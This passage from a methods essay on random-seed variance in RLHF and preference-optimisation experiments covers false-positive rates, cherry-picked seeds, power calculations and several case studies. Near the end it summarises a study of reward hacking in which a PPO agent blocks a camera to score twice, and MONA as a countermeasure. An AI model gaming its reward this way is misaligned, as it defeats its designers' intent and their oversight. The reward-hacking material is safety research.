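When both methods share one reward model, a_i appears in both scores and cancels. The interaction remains, and extra policy runs cannot reduce it because R does not appear in its row.

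In this example, the assumed standard deviations are 0.6 points for the reward-model draw, 0.5 for the interaction, 0.6 for the policy run and 0.3 for evaluation. The interaction figure is a guess, since nobody has measured it. Each arm gets ten policy runs.

| Design | Actual standard error of the difference | Standard error calculated from the runs |
|---|---|---|
| One separate reward model per arm | 1.14 | 0.30 |
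| One shared reward model | 0.77 | 0.30 |
| Ten shared reward models, one run per arm on each | 0.37 | 0.37 |

With one shared reward model, the lab's 95% interval would contain the method effect only about 58% of the time. With 100 policy runs per arm, the interval would be much narrower and would contain the effect only 21% of the time. The interval is still valid for the narrower question of how the two methods compare on that particular reward model.

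Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, give the general formula. If k results each have variance V and an average correlation ρ because they share something, then

variance of their average = V/k + ((k − 1)/k) · ρV.

The second term approaches ρV as the lab adds runs. In the example, V is 1.40 for the difference between one pair of runs, and ρ is 0.25/0.70, or about 0.36, so even an unlimited number of policy runs on one reward model would leave a variance of 0.50. Using three shared reward models, with a single run per arm on each, would give a slightly lower variance of 0.47.

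Bouthillier and colleagues found the same plateau in image and text classifiers. When they changed only the initial weights, keeping the data split and tuned hyperparameters fixed, averaging up to 100 runs was at most about as precise as averaging two fully independent runs. When they varied everything except the hyperparameter search, averaging up to 100 runs was as precise as averaging between 2 and 100 independent ones, depending on the task.

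The same error occurs whenever someone counts related results as independent. *Commutator Memory* (2026), which tests a correction to DPO updates, ran ten trials with each of three seeds. For one pair of datasets, treating the 30 trials as independent gave an interval from 0.22 to 0.67. Resampling whole seeds instead gave −0.11 to 0.60, which includes zero. Thirty policy runs spread over three reward models would likewise need to be resampled by reward model.

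### Matching the design to the method

If two methods differ in how they optimise the policy, for example in the algorithm or the form of the KL penalty, the best comparison runs both on the same several reward models. Sharing the reward models cancels any effect they have on both methods equally, and using several averages out the interaction, in which a particular reward model helps one method more than the other. One shared reward model is enough for a developer who has already settled on it and only needs to choose an optimiser, but not for a paper that recommends an optimiser to people with other reward models. If a whole field tests its optimisers on the same public reward model, its papers can agree with one another and all be skewed by the same interaction.

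If a method changes the reward model, through a new loss, cleaner labels or a different architecture, the arms cannot share one. Each arm then needs several reward models, with policies trained on each. In a comparison of PPO with basic DPO, only the PPO arm has a reward model, so all of that model's random effect, a_i + g_mi, ends up in the difference.

Giving both arms the same seed helps less than it may seem to. *When +1% Is Not Enough* (2025) recommends training both methods under each seed and analysing the differences. It derives the benefit from

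Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2 Cov(X, Y).

The last term helps only when the two scores tend to rise and fall together. Sharing a reward model gives them a covariance of σ²_a. Sharing a policy seed may add almost none, because the two runs soon diverge.

### How a 5% test becomes a 38% test

Suppose two methods are equally good. Each method's score has a spread of 2 points across training seeds and a standard error of 1 point from evaluation. A lab trains each method once and tests the difference at the 5% level, accounting only for evaluation error.

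The lab calculates the standard error of the difference as √(1² + 1²) = 1.41 points, so it declares a difference when the gap exceeds 1.96 × 1.41 = 2.77 points. But the gap also includes the luck of two training runs. Its real standard deviation is

√(2² + 2² + 1² + 1²) = 3.16 points.

The probability of a gap larger than 2.77 points in either direction is 2 · [1 − Φ(2.77/3.16)], or about 38%.

More generally, if r is the seed spread divided by the standard error of evaluation, the false-positive rate is

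2 · [1 − Φ(1.96/√(1 + r²))].

| Seed spread ÷ evaluation error | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 5% | 8% | 17% | 38% | 63% |

A bigger test set makes false positives more likely. With four times as many questions, the evaluation error halves, r rises from 2 to 4, and the false-positive rate rises from 38% to 63%. The rate rises because the lab measures the chance difference between its two training runs more precisely but still attributes it to the methods.

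Most groups have measured a spread across seeds of less than 2 points for averages over several benchmarks. With spreads of 0.3 to 0.8 points and the same evaluation error of 1 point, the false-positive rate would be 6% to 13%. But averages over large benchmarks also have smaller evaluation errors, and a spread of 0.8 points with an error of 0.4 gives a rate of 38%, the same as a spread of 2 points with an error of 1.

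Reimers and Gurevych (2018), in *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions*, measured this rate by comparing a method with itself. For each of seven tasks, such as finding names in text, they trained 100,000 small networks that differed only by seed. They labeled half of the networks "method A" and half "method B", then compared pairs with a standard test that accounts only for the choice of test sentences. Between 11% and 34% of the pairs differed significantly at the 5% level. Those rates correspond, by the formula above, to a seed spread of about 0.7 to 1.8 times the evaluation error. When they instead compared groups of 25 runs and tested the differences between runs, the rate was 4.6% to 5.2%, close to the expected 5%.

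### Picking the best seed, checkpoint or variant

Suppose the lab instead runs the new method five times, reports the highest score and compares it with one run of the baseline. If the methods are equally good, the new one scores higher five times out of six. With the same noise as before, the lab would find the new method significantly better 47% of the time using the evaluation-only test, compared with 19% when it runs each method once.

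*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) criticised papers that reported only the top few of several runs. *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (Islam, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2017) pointed out that several well-known code libraries included routines for finding the best seed.

Giving both arms the same number of attempts removes the built-in advantage, but it doesn't make the comparison reliable. Reimers and Gurevych also compared the best of 50 runs with the best of another 50, choosing each winner by its score on separate development data. Between 9% and 29% of these comparisons still showed a statistically significant difference. Development scores predicted test scores poorly, with rank correlations from about zero to 0.42.

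*Let's Play Again* (Clary, Foley and colleagues, 2019) warns that choosing the best run also favours erratic methods. Suppose two methods both average 60%, but the standard deviation across seeds is 1 point for one and 3 points for the other. The best of five runs would average 61.2% for the steadier method and 63.5% for the more erratic one. Retesting the winner on new questions would fairly estimate that policy's quality, but the policy would still be an unusually lucky example of its method.

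Reporting the best checkpoint, out of the copies of a policy that a lab saves during training, also inflates the score. If ten checkpoints are equally good and their test scores have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1 point, the highest score will be about 1.5 points too high on average. This bias cancels between two methods only if both have about the same number of checkpoints and equally noisy scores. Reporting the best checkpoint can also hide overoptimisation, because a policy that improves and then collapses is reported at its peak. A lab can avoid the bias by fixing the stopping point in advance or choosing it on separate data.

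Testing many variants has the same effect as testing many seeds. If a lab tries five useless variants of a method and reports the best, the chance of a significant win over the baseline is again 47%. Even with a valid 5% test, 20 independent comparisons produce at least one false positive 64% of the time.

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compared variants of DPO with the ordinary version on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model and five seeds per variant. ORPO scored 4.1 points higher than ordinary DPO (p = 0.013) and DPOP 3.9 points higher (p = 0.019). Both results pass the usual 0.05 threshold, but with 19 comparisons, about one p-value that low would be expected by chance. Correcting for this lowered the threshold to 0.0026, which neither variant met. Five seeds give little chance of meeting such a strict threshold, so the result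 doesn't rule out a real improvement.

In 12 of that experiment's 20 variants, all five seeds produced exactly the same final loss because the order of the data did not change with the seed. For each of these variants, the five runs may be a single training run repeated five times.

Publication adds another round of selection. Suppose there are 100 new methods, of which 80 have no effect and 20 add a real 2 points. Each lab runs its method and a baseline once, with the same noise as in the 38% example. About 15 of the useless methods and 8 of the useful ones would appear significantly better than the baseline. If only those 23 results are published, about two thirds of the published improvements are false.

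### Why significant results from weak designs are too large

In that example, the average reported gain for the eight useful methods would be 5 points, although their true gain is 2. Only results larger than 2.77 points count as significant, so a method with a true gain of 2 passes only when noise raises its measured gain above that threshold, and the published estimate includes that noise.

The table shows this calculation for a true effect of 1 point and one run per arm. The second column assumes that the lab already knows how much scores vary between seeds and includes that variation in the test.

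| | Test counts only evaluation error | Test counts all the noise |
|---|---|---|
| Gap needed for significance | 2.8 points | 6.2 points |
| Chance of a significant result | 40% | 6% |
| Share of significant results that favour the wrong method | 29% | 19% |
| Average size of a significant difference | 4.6 points | 7.5 points |

The correct test protects against false positives, but it can't make up for too few runs. With too few, only a very large measured gap can pass, so the gaps that pass exaggerate the true difference between methods even more.

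*Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) calls a significant result in the wrong direction a type S (sign) error, and one that exaggerates the effect a type M (magnitude) error. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) repeats one of its examples, a study with a 6% chance of detecting the true effect. The study's significant results would overstate the effect by a factor of 9.7 on average, and 24% of them would point in the wrong direction.

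Tests in language research have long been too small for the gains that papers report. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) examined papers that claimed record scores on common language benchmarks. On MRPC, which tests whether two sentences mean the same thing, the average claimed improvement was 0.63 points, but an improvement must be about 1.62 points to have an 80% chance of being detected. That calculation accounts only for the limited number of test questions, so variation between seeds would further increase the improvement needed.

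*Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* argues that type S and type M errors are not useful for designing or interpreting a study, and that researchers should instead test whether an effect exceeds a minimum size worth caring about. That is a good way to plan an experiment, but it doesn't remove the exaggeration, because publishing only estimates above any threshold favours those inflated by chance.

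### Ten runs of one algorithm, split in two

In a well-known demonstration of false differences in reinforcement learning, Henderson and colleagues trained a simulated two-legged runner called HalfCheetah ten times with TRPO, a predecessor of PPO, changing only the random seed. They then split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and a t-test between the groups gave t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016.

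The reported p-value of 0.0016 is less reliable than it looks. An ordinary t-test on five runs per group would give a p-value of about 0.00002 for a t of −9.09. The paper describes its figures as an average over the entire training curve, which may explain the mismatch. A permutation test on the ten final scores could not give a p-value below 1/126, or about 0.008, because there are only 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five.

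Islam and colleagues report the same t and p for HalfCheetah, and the two papers share several authors, so the two results count as one demonstration. Islam and colleagues also ran the comparison on Hopper, a one-legged robot, and found no significant difference (p = 0.18).

In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) compared DDPG, another algorithm for controlling robots, with itself on HalfCheetah, using five seeds per group, and got a false positive (p = 0.031). They then measured how often false positives occur by repeatedly drawing two groups from 42 runs of one algorithm. With five runs per group, Welch's t-test, which allows the groups to have different variances, gave false positives slightly more than 5% of the time. A bootstrap test, which resamples the observed scores, gave them about 10% of the time.

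Groups of five seeds can look very different by chance, but a suitable test across seeds mostly keeps the error rate near its stated level. The HalfCheetah results are a much stronger argument against judging methods from one run, or from how two curves look, than against testing with five seeds.

### How far this applies to language models

HalfCheetah agents start from random weights and have to learn everything during the run. In RLHF, policies usually start from the same fine-tuned model, which can already write good answers, and a KL penalty often keeps them close to it. Two RLHF runs therefore have less room to diverge.

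When Henderson and colleagues trained HalfCheetah with PPO on five seeds, the average return was 3,043, with a 95% interval from 1,920 to 4,165. That implies a standard deviation of about 1,300, or roughly 40% of the average. For language models, the standard deviation estimated from the RewardBench 2 pairs was about 0.76 points on scores near 60, or little more than 1%. It is fairer to compare this with the improvement from training, which was about 6 points. The spread is then about 13%, still much smaller than for HalfCheetah but large enough to matter when methods differ by a point or less.

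Several recent papers report both the gap between two methods and the spread between seeds. *MLToolBench* (2026) trained 35-billion-parameter agents for machine-learning work, using either its own method, SPICE, or outcome-only reinforcement learning. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) compared a new version of DPO with standard DPO. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) trained code-writing models using different rules for which test cases to keep. Ma and colleagues compared their search agents with two earlier kinds, AutoRefine and Thinker. The last column shows how often a single run of each method would rank the two methods in the opposite order, assuming the measured gaps and spreads are the true ones.

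| Comparison | Gap | Seed spread in each arm | Chance that single runs reverse the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MLToolBench*: SPICE and outcome-only rewards, familiar tasks | 20.8 points | 0.6 and 1.0 | Almost none |
| *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization*: new and ordinary DPO | 3.9 to 4.6 | 0.3 to 0.5 | Almost none |
| Ma and colleagues: their method and AutoRefine | 2.4 | 0.8 and 0.8 | 2% |
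| Ma and colleagues: their method and Thinker | 0.1 | 0.8 and 0.7 | 46% |
| *Correctness vs Efficiency*: two rules for test cases, 32 billion parameters | 0.1 | 0.5 and 0.2 | 43% |

A single run per method would have been enough for the largest gaps in this table, but nearly useless for the smallest. Verma is stricter, accepting a single seed for measurements such as training speed but not for a 2-point accuracy gain. That is the right default when a lab doesn't know how much its results vary across seeds. If that spread is known to be 0.5 points for each method, however, a 2-point gap would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. With a spread of about five points, as in Verma's own runs, the same gap would be almost no evidence that one method is better.

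Runs that start from a pretrained model can also differ widely. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek, without reinforcement learning. Three runs that differed only by seed scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. The lowest-scoring run failed to give its answer in the requested form on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% for the others. This looks more like the robot experiments, where some runs fail in a way that others don't, than like small random variation around an average.

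Starting every run from the same checkpoint also lowers the spread, because it holds a source of randomness fixed, just as sharing one reward model does. *MLToolBench* notes that its three seeds measure only the variation from reinforcement learning, because all its runs began from one fine-tuned model. If that checkpoint happens to suit one method better, every run will repeat the advantage. None of the comparisons in the table retrained a preference reward model between runs either, so they leave out the reward-model draw and the interaction that a full RLHF pipeline would add.

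## Comparisons that changed when the runs were repeated

Several research teams have recently trained each method more than once, and some differences from one run vanished or reversed in the others, which shows that single runs can mislead. Most of these experiments used no learned reward model, so they can't show that the reward model's seed was responsible. One team did train policies on learned reward models, but it kept each reward model fixed and changed only the policy seed.

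### Twenty versions of DPO

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* compared plain DPO with 19 variants and found none significantly better after correction for multiple comparisons. Plain DPO averaged 49.8%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points between seeds. Eleven variants averaged more, led by ORPO, which combines supervised fine-tuning and preference training in one loss and scored 4.1 points higher than plain DPO over five seeds. Only SimPO, which drops the comparison with the starting model and adjusts for response length, was significantly worse, scoring 11.5 points lower. The preference pairs came from the model's own answers to GSM8K problems, so the comparison involved no learned reward model.

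Five seeds are too few to support the paper's conclusion that changing the loss function brings negligible gains. If both methods had a seed spread of 2 points, five seeds each would detect a true 4-point gain about 79% of the time at the usual 5% threshold, but only about a quarter of the time at the corrected threshold. With the spreads measured for ORPO and plain DPO, the gap would have needed to be about 6.3 points to be significant. With a spread of 2 points, the design has about an 11% chance of detecting a 1-point effect even without the correction, not the 80% that the paper states.

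### A data sampler that ignored the seed

These calculations assume that the five runs were independent, but changing the seed did not change the order of the data. PyTorch's DistributedSampler, which shuffles the training examples and divides them among GPUs, has its own seed. That seed is 0 by default, and the code never set it to the run's seed. Nothing else differed between DPO runs, so runs with different seeds produced exactly the same updates. In the paper's main comparison of methods, DPO scored 51.18% with each of the seeds 42, 123 and 456.

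A reader who saw only the standard deviation of zero might have thought DPO was very stable. After fixing the code, the author retrained five methods with three seeds each.

| Method | Score before the repair | Scores after the repair | New average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 54.7% | 53.9%, 55.2%, 54.0% | 54.4% |
| IPO | 52.4% | 52.5%, 52.2%, 52.0% | 52.2% |
| KTO | 51.7% | 51.3%, 53.2%, 48.9% | 51.2% |
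| DPO | 51.2% | 49.6%, 49.4%, 48.2% | 49.1% |
| SimPO | 43.4% | 36.9%, 38.1%, 41.1% | 38.7% |

The order of the methods stayed the same, but DPO and SimPO scored lower in every new run than they had originally. The lead of IPO, a variant with a squared loss, over DPO grew from 1.2 to 3.2 points. All three new IPO runs scored higher than all three new DPO runs, and Welch's t-test on the six scores gives a p-value of about 0.01. This is weak evidence at best, because there were only three runs per method and several comparisons to choose from. But IPO also led by 2.6 points in the larger comparison, so the repaired runs give some reason to think that it may improve on plain DPO.

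The results for the 20 versions also contain an unexplained inconsistency. Although 12 of them had identical final losses across seeds, accuracy varied across seeds for all 20, with a standard deviation of at least 0.6 points. The evaluation always took the model's most likely answer, so identical models should have scored identically, as they did in the main comparison. ORPO was not among the five retrained methods, and its 4.1-point lead needs to be retested with seeds that demonstrably change the training run.

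The fault is easy to miss because the code accepts a seed and runs normally. A researcher can catch it by starting two short runs with different seeds and comparing either the order of their examples or their losses after a few steps.

### SimPO's move from last place to first

SimPO ranked last at 1.5 billion parameters but first at 7 billion, where it scored 85.8%, compared with 83.9% for DPO and 76.4% for supervised fine-tuning. The paper attributes this reversal to model size.

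SimPO's best run after the repair scored 41.1%, seven points below DPO's worst, which is strong evidence that SimPO ranked last. The evidence that it ranked first among the 7-billion-parameter models is much weaker, because the author did not rerun those models after the repair. Their reported standard deviations of zero suggest that each method had, in effect, one training run. SimPO led DPO by only 2 points at this size, while two DPO runs at 3 billion parameters differed by 4 points after the repair (16.5% and 12.4%).

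SimPO's first place also depends on the scoring rule. The main results count an answer only if the model writes it in the requested form. A more flexible rule, which looks for the answer elsewhere in the response, gives a different order at 7 billion parameters:

| Method | Strict scoring | Flexible scoring |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 85.8% | 81.0% |
| DPO | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| IPO | 81.4% | 83.1% |
| KTO | 80.2% | 82.5% |
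| Supervised fine-tuning | 76.4% | 80.3% |

With flexible scoring, SimPO falls to fourth place, 4 points behind DPO. Its deficit seems to shrink in the larger model, but it is unclear whether SimPO becomes the best method, and more seeds alone would not settle which scoring rule to prefer.

### Online reinforcement learning held up on one benchmark

One difference in the same paper remained when the runs were repeated. SGRPO, a version of GRPO, trains the model on its own sampled answers, which a program marks as right or wrong. Its three runs at 1.5 billion parameters scored 57.5%, 57.9% and 58.6%. These runs differed despite the sampler fault because the model sampled different answers under each seed.

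The worst SGRPO run beat the best run of supervised fine-tuning by 2.3 points and the best DPO run by 7.9. The average leads were 3.6 and 8.9 points, several times the spread between seeds. SGRPO also used about 12 times as much GPU time as supervised fine-tuning, so the two training recipes were not compared at equal compute.

The advantage did not appear on MATH, a harder set of 5,000 problems. There, five methods, including SGRPO and DPO, scored within 0.54 points of one another, and SGRPO came fourth. The sampling error of each score is about 0.6 points, so their order is weak evidence of which method is better.

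### Two rewards, six runs and a change of sign

Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, trained an assistant, Qwen3-8B, to follow a group conversation and decide at each point whether to speak. The model wrote out its reasoning before each decision, and they wanted that reasoning to influence the decision. They compared two rewards using GRPO. The first rewarded only correct decisions. The second added a 30% bonus to a correct decision if finishing the reasoning led to a different choice than cutting it off partway. Both rewards were calculated by a program rather than a learned reward model.

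To measure the influence of the reasoning, they altered it and counted how often the decision changed. In one test they kept only the first half. In the other they replaced the reasoning with neutral text of the same length. The dependence gap is

share of decisions changed by neutral text − share changed by keeping only the first half.

A positive gap means that the first half of the reasoning pulled the model towards its original decision more than meaningless text did. Before reinforcement learning, the gap was 12.6 points (40.3% − 27.7%). Mendi and Bent then did three training runs with each reward.

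| Reward | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions only | +4.6 | −7.0 | +11.0 | +2.9 |
| Correct decisions plus bonus | +8.0 | +11.0 | +6.3 | +8.4 |

Each of the six gaps was statistically significant in a test across conversations, including the negative one (p = 0.0015). A researcher who had trained only the second run with the plain reward could have reported that the content of the reasoning pushed decisions the wrong way, and one who had trained only the third could have reported the opposite, with an even smaller p-value. Either test would have been valid for the model tested, but would not have measured how the reward usually affects training.

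Choosing one run from each row gives nine single-run comparisons. The bonus does better in six of them, the plain reward does better in two, and one is a tie. The measured benefit of the bonus ranges from −4.7 to +18.0 points. Comparing all three runs from each row gives an average benefit of 5.6 points, with a p-value of about 0.4.

The experiment provides little evidence that the bonus works. All six trained models, with or without the bonus, had a smaller gap than the model they started from. The experiment does not rule out a useful effect either, because the three runs with the plain reward had a standard deviation of 9 points, and with that much variation three runs per reward could miss quite a large benefit.

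### An improvement on the first attempt that did not recur

In ordinary GRPO, every correct answer to a problem receives the same credit, so a common solution method receives more total credit than a rare one. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* introduces Cue-GRPO, which groups correct answers by the mathematical steps they contain and gives more credit to answers in small groups. This is meant to preserve unusual solutions, which should help when a model can make many attempts at a problem. The answers were checked by a program rather than a learned reward model.

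The team trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen maths model with each method and sampled 256 answers to each of 90 AIME problems. They used seed 42 for the main experiment and later added two more seeds. The table shows the share of problems solved on one attempt and the share solved at least once in 256 attempts.

| Seed | One attempt: Cue-GRPO | One attempt: GRPO | Difference | 256 attempts: Cue-GRPO | 256 attempts: GRPO | Difference |
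|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 8.6% | 7.6% | +1.0 | 52.2% | 47.8% | +4.4 |
| 7 | 8.3% | 8.4% | −0.1 | 46.7% | 43.3% | +3.4 |
| 123 | 8.2% | 8.7% | −0.5 | 46.7% | 44.4% | +2.3 |

In the main experiment, Cue-GRPO was better at every number of attempts. The one-point gain in first-attempt accuracy did not recur with either of the other seeds, and the average difference is only 0.1 points. It is still plausible that Cue-GRPO does not lower first-attempt accuracy.

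The gain at 256 attempts appeared with all three seeds. The method was designed to produce this gain, which makes it more credible than an unexpected one. But the differences were only four, three and two problems out of 90. If the methods were equally good, all three seeds would favour Cue-GRPO one time in eight. A t-test that pairs the runs by seed gives a p-value of about 0.03, while one that treats them as independent gives about 0.2. The paired p-value is lower because seed 42 gave the highest score for both methods, but three seeds are too few to tell whether the two methods' scores move together.

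The team also retrained both methods for a separate set of experiments, using the same seed and settings as the main runs. GRPO solved 37.8% of the problems within 128 attempts, down from 41.7% in the main run. Some of that 3.9-point drop may come from sampling new answers for the test, but it is larger than Cue-GRPO's 3.0-point lead at 128 attempts in the main experiment. Cue-GRPO led again in the new runs, this time by 5.5 points, but the size of its gain remains uncertain.

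A single pair of runs on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct followed the same pattern. Cue-GRPO scored 0.1 points lower with one attempt and 3.4 points higher with 256 attempts.

### A smaller gain with better support

VEPO, the method in *The Illusion of Diversity*, also changes GRPO to encourage varied correct solutions. It adds a term to the training objective that favours spreading probability over different correct answers and excludes wrong ones. A program supplied the rewards, as with Cue-GRPO. The paper compares the average accuracy of VEPO and GRPO on six maths benchmarks, using the same three seeds for both methods at each of two model sizes and sampling 32 answers per problem.

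| Model size | Gain, seed 0 | Gain, seed 1 | Gain, seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | +2.1 | +2.4 | +2.1 |
| 7 billion | +2.3 | +2.4 | +1.9 |

VEPO's average gain is 2.2 points at both sizes, while GRPO's scores had standard deviations of only 0.5 and 0.4 points between seeds. VEPO's gain is about half as large as ORPO's 4.1-point lead over plain DPO, but much more reliable.

The repeated runs support VEPO's average gain, but not a gain on each benchmark. In the paper's main results for the smaller model, VEPO led by 5.9 points on AMC 2023 and by 0.1 on AIME 2025. The team also tuned the strength of VEPO's extra term on separate validation data. More seeds would not remove any advantage VEPO gained from this tuning.

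### Five conclusions withdrawn after retraining one model

In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, the team fine-tuned models to reason in Greek and found that accuracy hardly improved. For several weeks they treated this as a training-data problem and built five more datasets. Then they ran the three-seed test, in which scores ranged from 68.7% to 76.4%. Every difference they had interpreted between datasets and training schedules was smaller than that 7.7-point range, so they withdrew five conclusions they had already written down.

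These runs used no reward model. The seed changed only the data order and the starting values of the small adapter trained on top of the model.

Two of the three scores were only 0.2 points apart. With only those two seeds, the team might have concluded that seeds hardly mattered. The 95% interval for the standard deviation runs from 2.3 to 27.7 points, so other setups could be much steadier or much more erratic than this one.

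Large seed noise also weakens findings of no effect. The team scored its training examples by how clearly they showed a line of reasoning, and expected the top-scoring quarter to beat a random quarter by more than 2 points. The selected examples gave 69.5% and the random ones 69.0%, so the team concluded that selection had no effect. But if each score comes from one run and the standard deviation is 4.4 points, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of about 6 points. The result would then be compatible with a benefit of 2 points, or even 10.

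One accuracy difference remained when the runs were repeated. Adding a second training phase, on examples without written-out reasoning, lowered accuracy by 6.9 points. The estimate comes from comparing 15 separately trained models (permutation test, p = 0.0008). The drop is only slightly larger than some of the effects the team withdrew, but it doesn't depend on any one run.

The changes in reasoning language and length were far larger than the variation between runs. The base model never reasoned in Greek in 1,000 test responses, while all three retrained models did so almost every time. The retrained models' median reasoning lengths were 132, 148 and 152 words, compared with about 1,010 for the base model. One run per method would have been enough to detect either change. The share of answers in the requested format varied much more between runs.

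### Repeated runs with learned reward models

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to RLHF. It studies online DPO, in which the policy keeps producing new responses during training and a reward model or a larger language model labels the better response in each pair. It compares choosing these pairs at random with active selection, which first picks prompts on which the policy is uncertain and then the pairs that the policy separates most clearly.

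Each arm was trained with three seeds, using three public learned reward models (DeBERTa, Skywork and Beaver) and several GPT-5 models as labellers. The table shows how often the trained policy's responses beat the starting model's, with the standard deviation across seeds.

| Task and policy | Labeller | Random pairs | Active selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, Llama-3.2-3B | DeBERTa | 73.7% ± 38.7 | 96.5% ± 0.3 |
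| Harmlessness, Llama-3.2-3B | Skywork | 77.1% ± 2.8 | 72.7% ± 2.2 |
| Harmlessness, Gemma-2B | Beaver | 54.9% ± 19.9 | 75.9% ± 20.2 |
| Harmlessness, Qwen3-1.7B | GPT-5-mini | 85.1% ± 1.2 | 66.4% ± 1.0 |
| Helpfulness, Llama-3.2-3B | Skywork | 92.5% ± 2.7 | 72.0% ± 1.9 |
| General instructions, Llama-3.2-3B | DeBERTa | 80.7% ± 2.0 | 43.9% ± 34.1 |
| General instructions, Llama-3.2-3B | Skywork | 45.9% ± 25.8 | 53.4% ± 1.9 |

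The largest spreads probably come from collapsed runs. In the first row, an average of 73.7% and a standard deviation of 38.7 points would fit two runs near 96% and one near 29%. In that case, a researcher who trained one run per arm would usually find a tie, but would occasionally find active selection ahead by more than 60 points.

A policy could also collapse without a drop in its win rate. In one run that trained Gemma with Beaver, the policy's responses grew shorter until all 16 sampled responses were empty, while its measured win rate rose above 70%. Oh and colleagues therefore also tested the policies on seven standard benchmarks, where collapsed policies lost much of their accuracy.

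Active selection may prevent collapse in fragile settings. On the harmlessness task, the change in benchmark accuracy had a standard deviation above 14 points in three of the arms that used random pairs and in none that used active selection. This difference could be luck, since a single failed run is enough to produce a spread that large. On general instructions, three arms of each kind had a standard deviation above 14 points.

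Some differences were much larger than the noise, and in those cases random selection of pairs beat active selection. Random selection led by 20.5 points on helpfulness with Llama and Skywork, and by 18.7 points on harmlessness with Qwen and GPT-5-mini. Active selection also made each cycle of labelling and training take about 20 times as long.

Changing the reward model could reverse the order of the two methods. With Llama on the harmlessness task, active selection had the higher average when DeBERTa supplied the labels, but random selection did when Skywork supplied them. The DeBERTa result is weak evidence because one of its runs appears to have collapsed. The two reward models also differ in size, architecture and training data, so the reversal doesn't show how the results would change if the same reward model were retrained with a new seed.

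Oh and colleagues also used the same trained copy of each reward model for every seed, so if that copy happened to give one selection method an advantage, all three runs would share it.

### A reproduction without new full-length runs

Researchers can also reproduce a result by checking the original data, but this does not test whether new training runs would give the same result. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, re-examined an experiment on reward hacking, in which an agent earns reward in a way its designers did not intend. The agent moves boxes in a small grid world, where it can block a camera and then score twice. MONA, the method under test, limits how far ahead the agent plans and rewards it for actions approved by an overseer who considers longer-term consequences.

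In the original results, an agent trained with ordinary PPO cheated in 91.5% of cases, and one trained with MONA never did. Heath confirmed these figures from the original team's released result files, but this check added no new seeds. Ordinary seed noise is unlikely to explain such a large difference, and the original experiments averaged over ten trials.

Heath then replaced the exact overseer with learned classifiers, which act much like a reward model. They predict whether an action is intended behaviour or cheating, and the difference between the two predictions is the reward. These pilot runs lasted 768 to 3,072 PPO steps, compared with about a million in the original. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it completed the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under the exact overseer.

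Heath attributes the low success rate to insufficient training. The absence of cheating is therefore limited evidence of safety, since an agent that has barely learned the task may not have learned to cheat either. Testing whether a learned overseer is reliably safe would require training several classifiers with different seeds and running the agent at full length with each.

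## How many seeds a reproduction needs

The number of runs a reproduction needs depends mostly on how much results vary across seeds compared with the size of the claimed effect. Doubling the spread across seeds, or halving the effect, quadruples the number of runs needed.

### The power formula

Suppose a lab runs each of two methods n times, and each method's score has a standard deviation of σ between runs. The difference between the two averages then has a standard error of σ√(2/n). The lab declares a difference when the gap is larger than z_α standard errors, where z_α = 1.96 for a 5% test.

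Power is the chance that the test finds a difference when the method effect is really Δ. The usual target is 80%, and to reach it Δ has to be another z_β = 0.84 standard errors above the threshold:

Δ = (z_α + z_β) · σ√(2/n), which gives n = 2(z_α + z_β)²σ²/Δ² ≈ 15.7 · (σ/Δ)².

The table gives the number of runs per arm, rounded up.

| Seed spread σ | Effect of 1 point | 2 points | 3 points | 4 points | 5 points |
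|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 16 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 points | 63 | 16 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 points | 392 | 98 | 44 | 25 | 16 |

The RewardBench 2 pairs give a rough estimate of 0.76 points for the spread. If that estimate is right, a lab needs 10 runs per arm to detect a 1-point effect and 37 to detect a half-point effect.

The last row matches Verma, who uses a spread of 5 points and concludes that most small gains reported in reinforcement learning were based on too few seeds to support them. In one caption, Verma describes a 5-point gain as defensible at three seeds, but the table below it labels that result only "suggestive" and lists 16 seeds as the requirement. The table is right, since three runs per arm would detect such a gain only about 16% of the time.

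The σ in the formula has to be the spread between complete, separately trained runs. Verma warns against using the variation between checkpoints of one run or the sampling error of the test set. Repeating only the policy runs leaves out the variation that comes from retraining the reward model.

The formula also assumes the lab knows σ exactly. A t-test estimates σ from the same runs, so it needs about one more run per arm (z_α²/4 ≈ 0.96). For a 3-point effect and a 2-point spread, the requirement rises from 7 runs per arm to 8. The t-test needs three runs where the table shows one.

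Testing many methods at once also raises the number of runs needed. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* makes 19 comparisons, so its corrected significance threshold is 0.0026. This raises z_α to about 3.0, and each arm needs nearly twice as many runs.

### When the spread is itself uncertain

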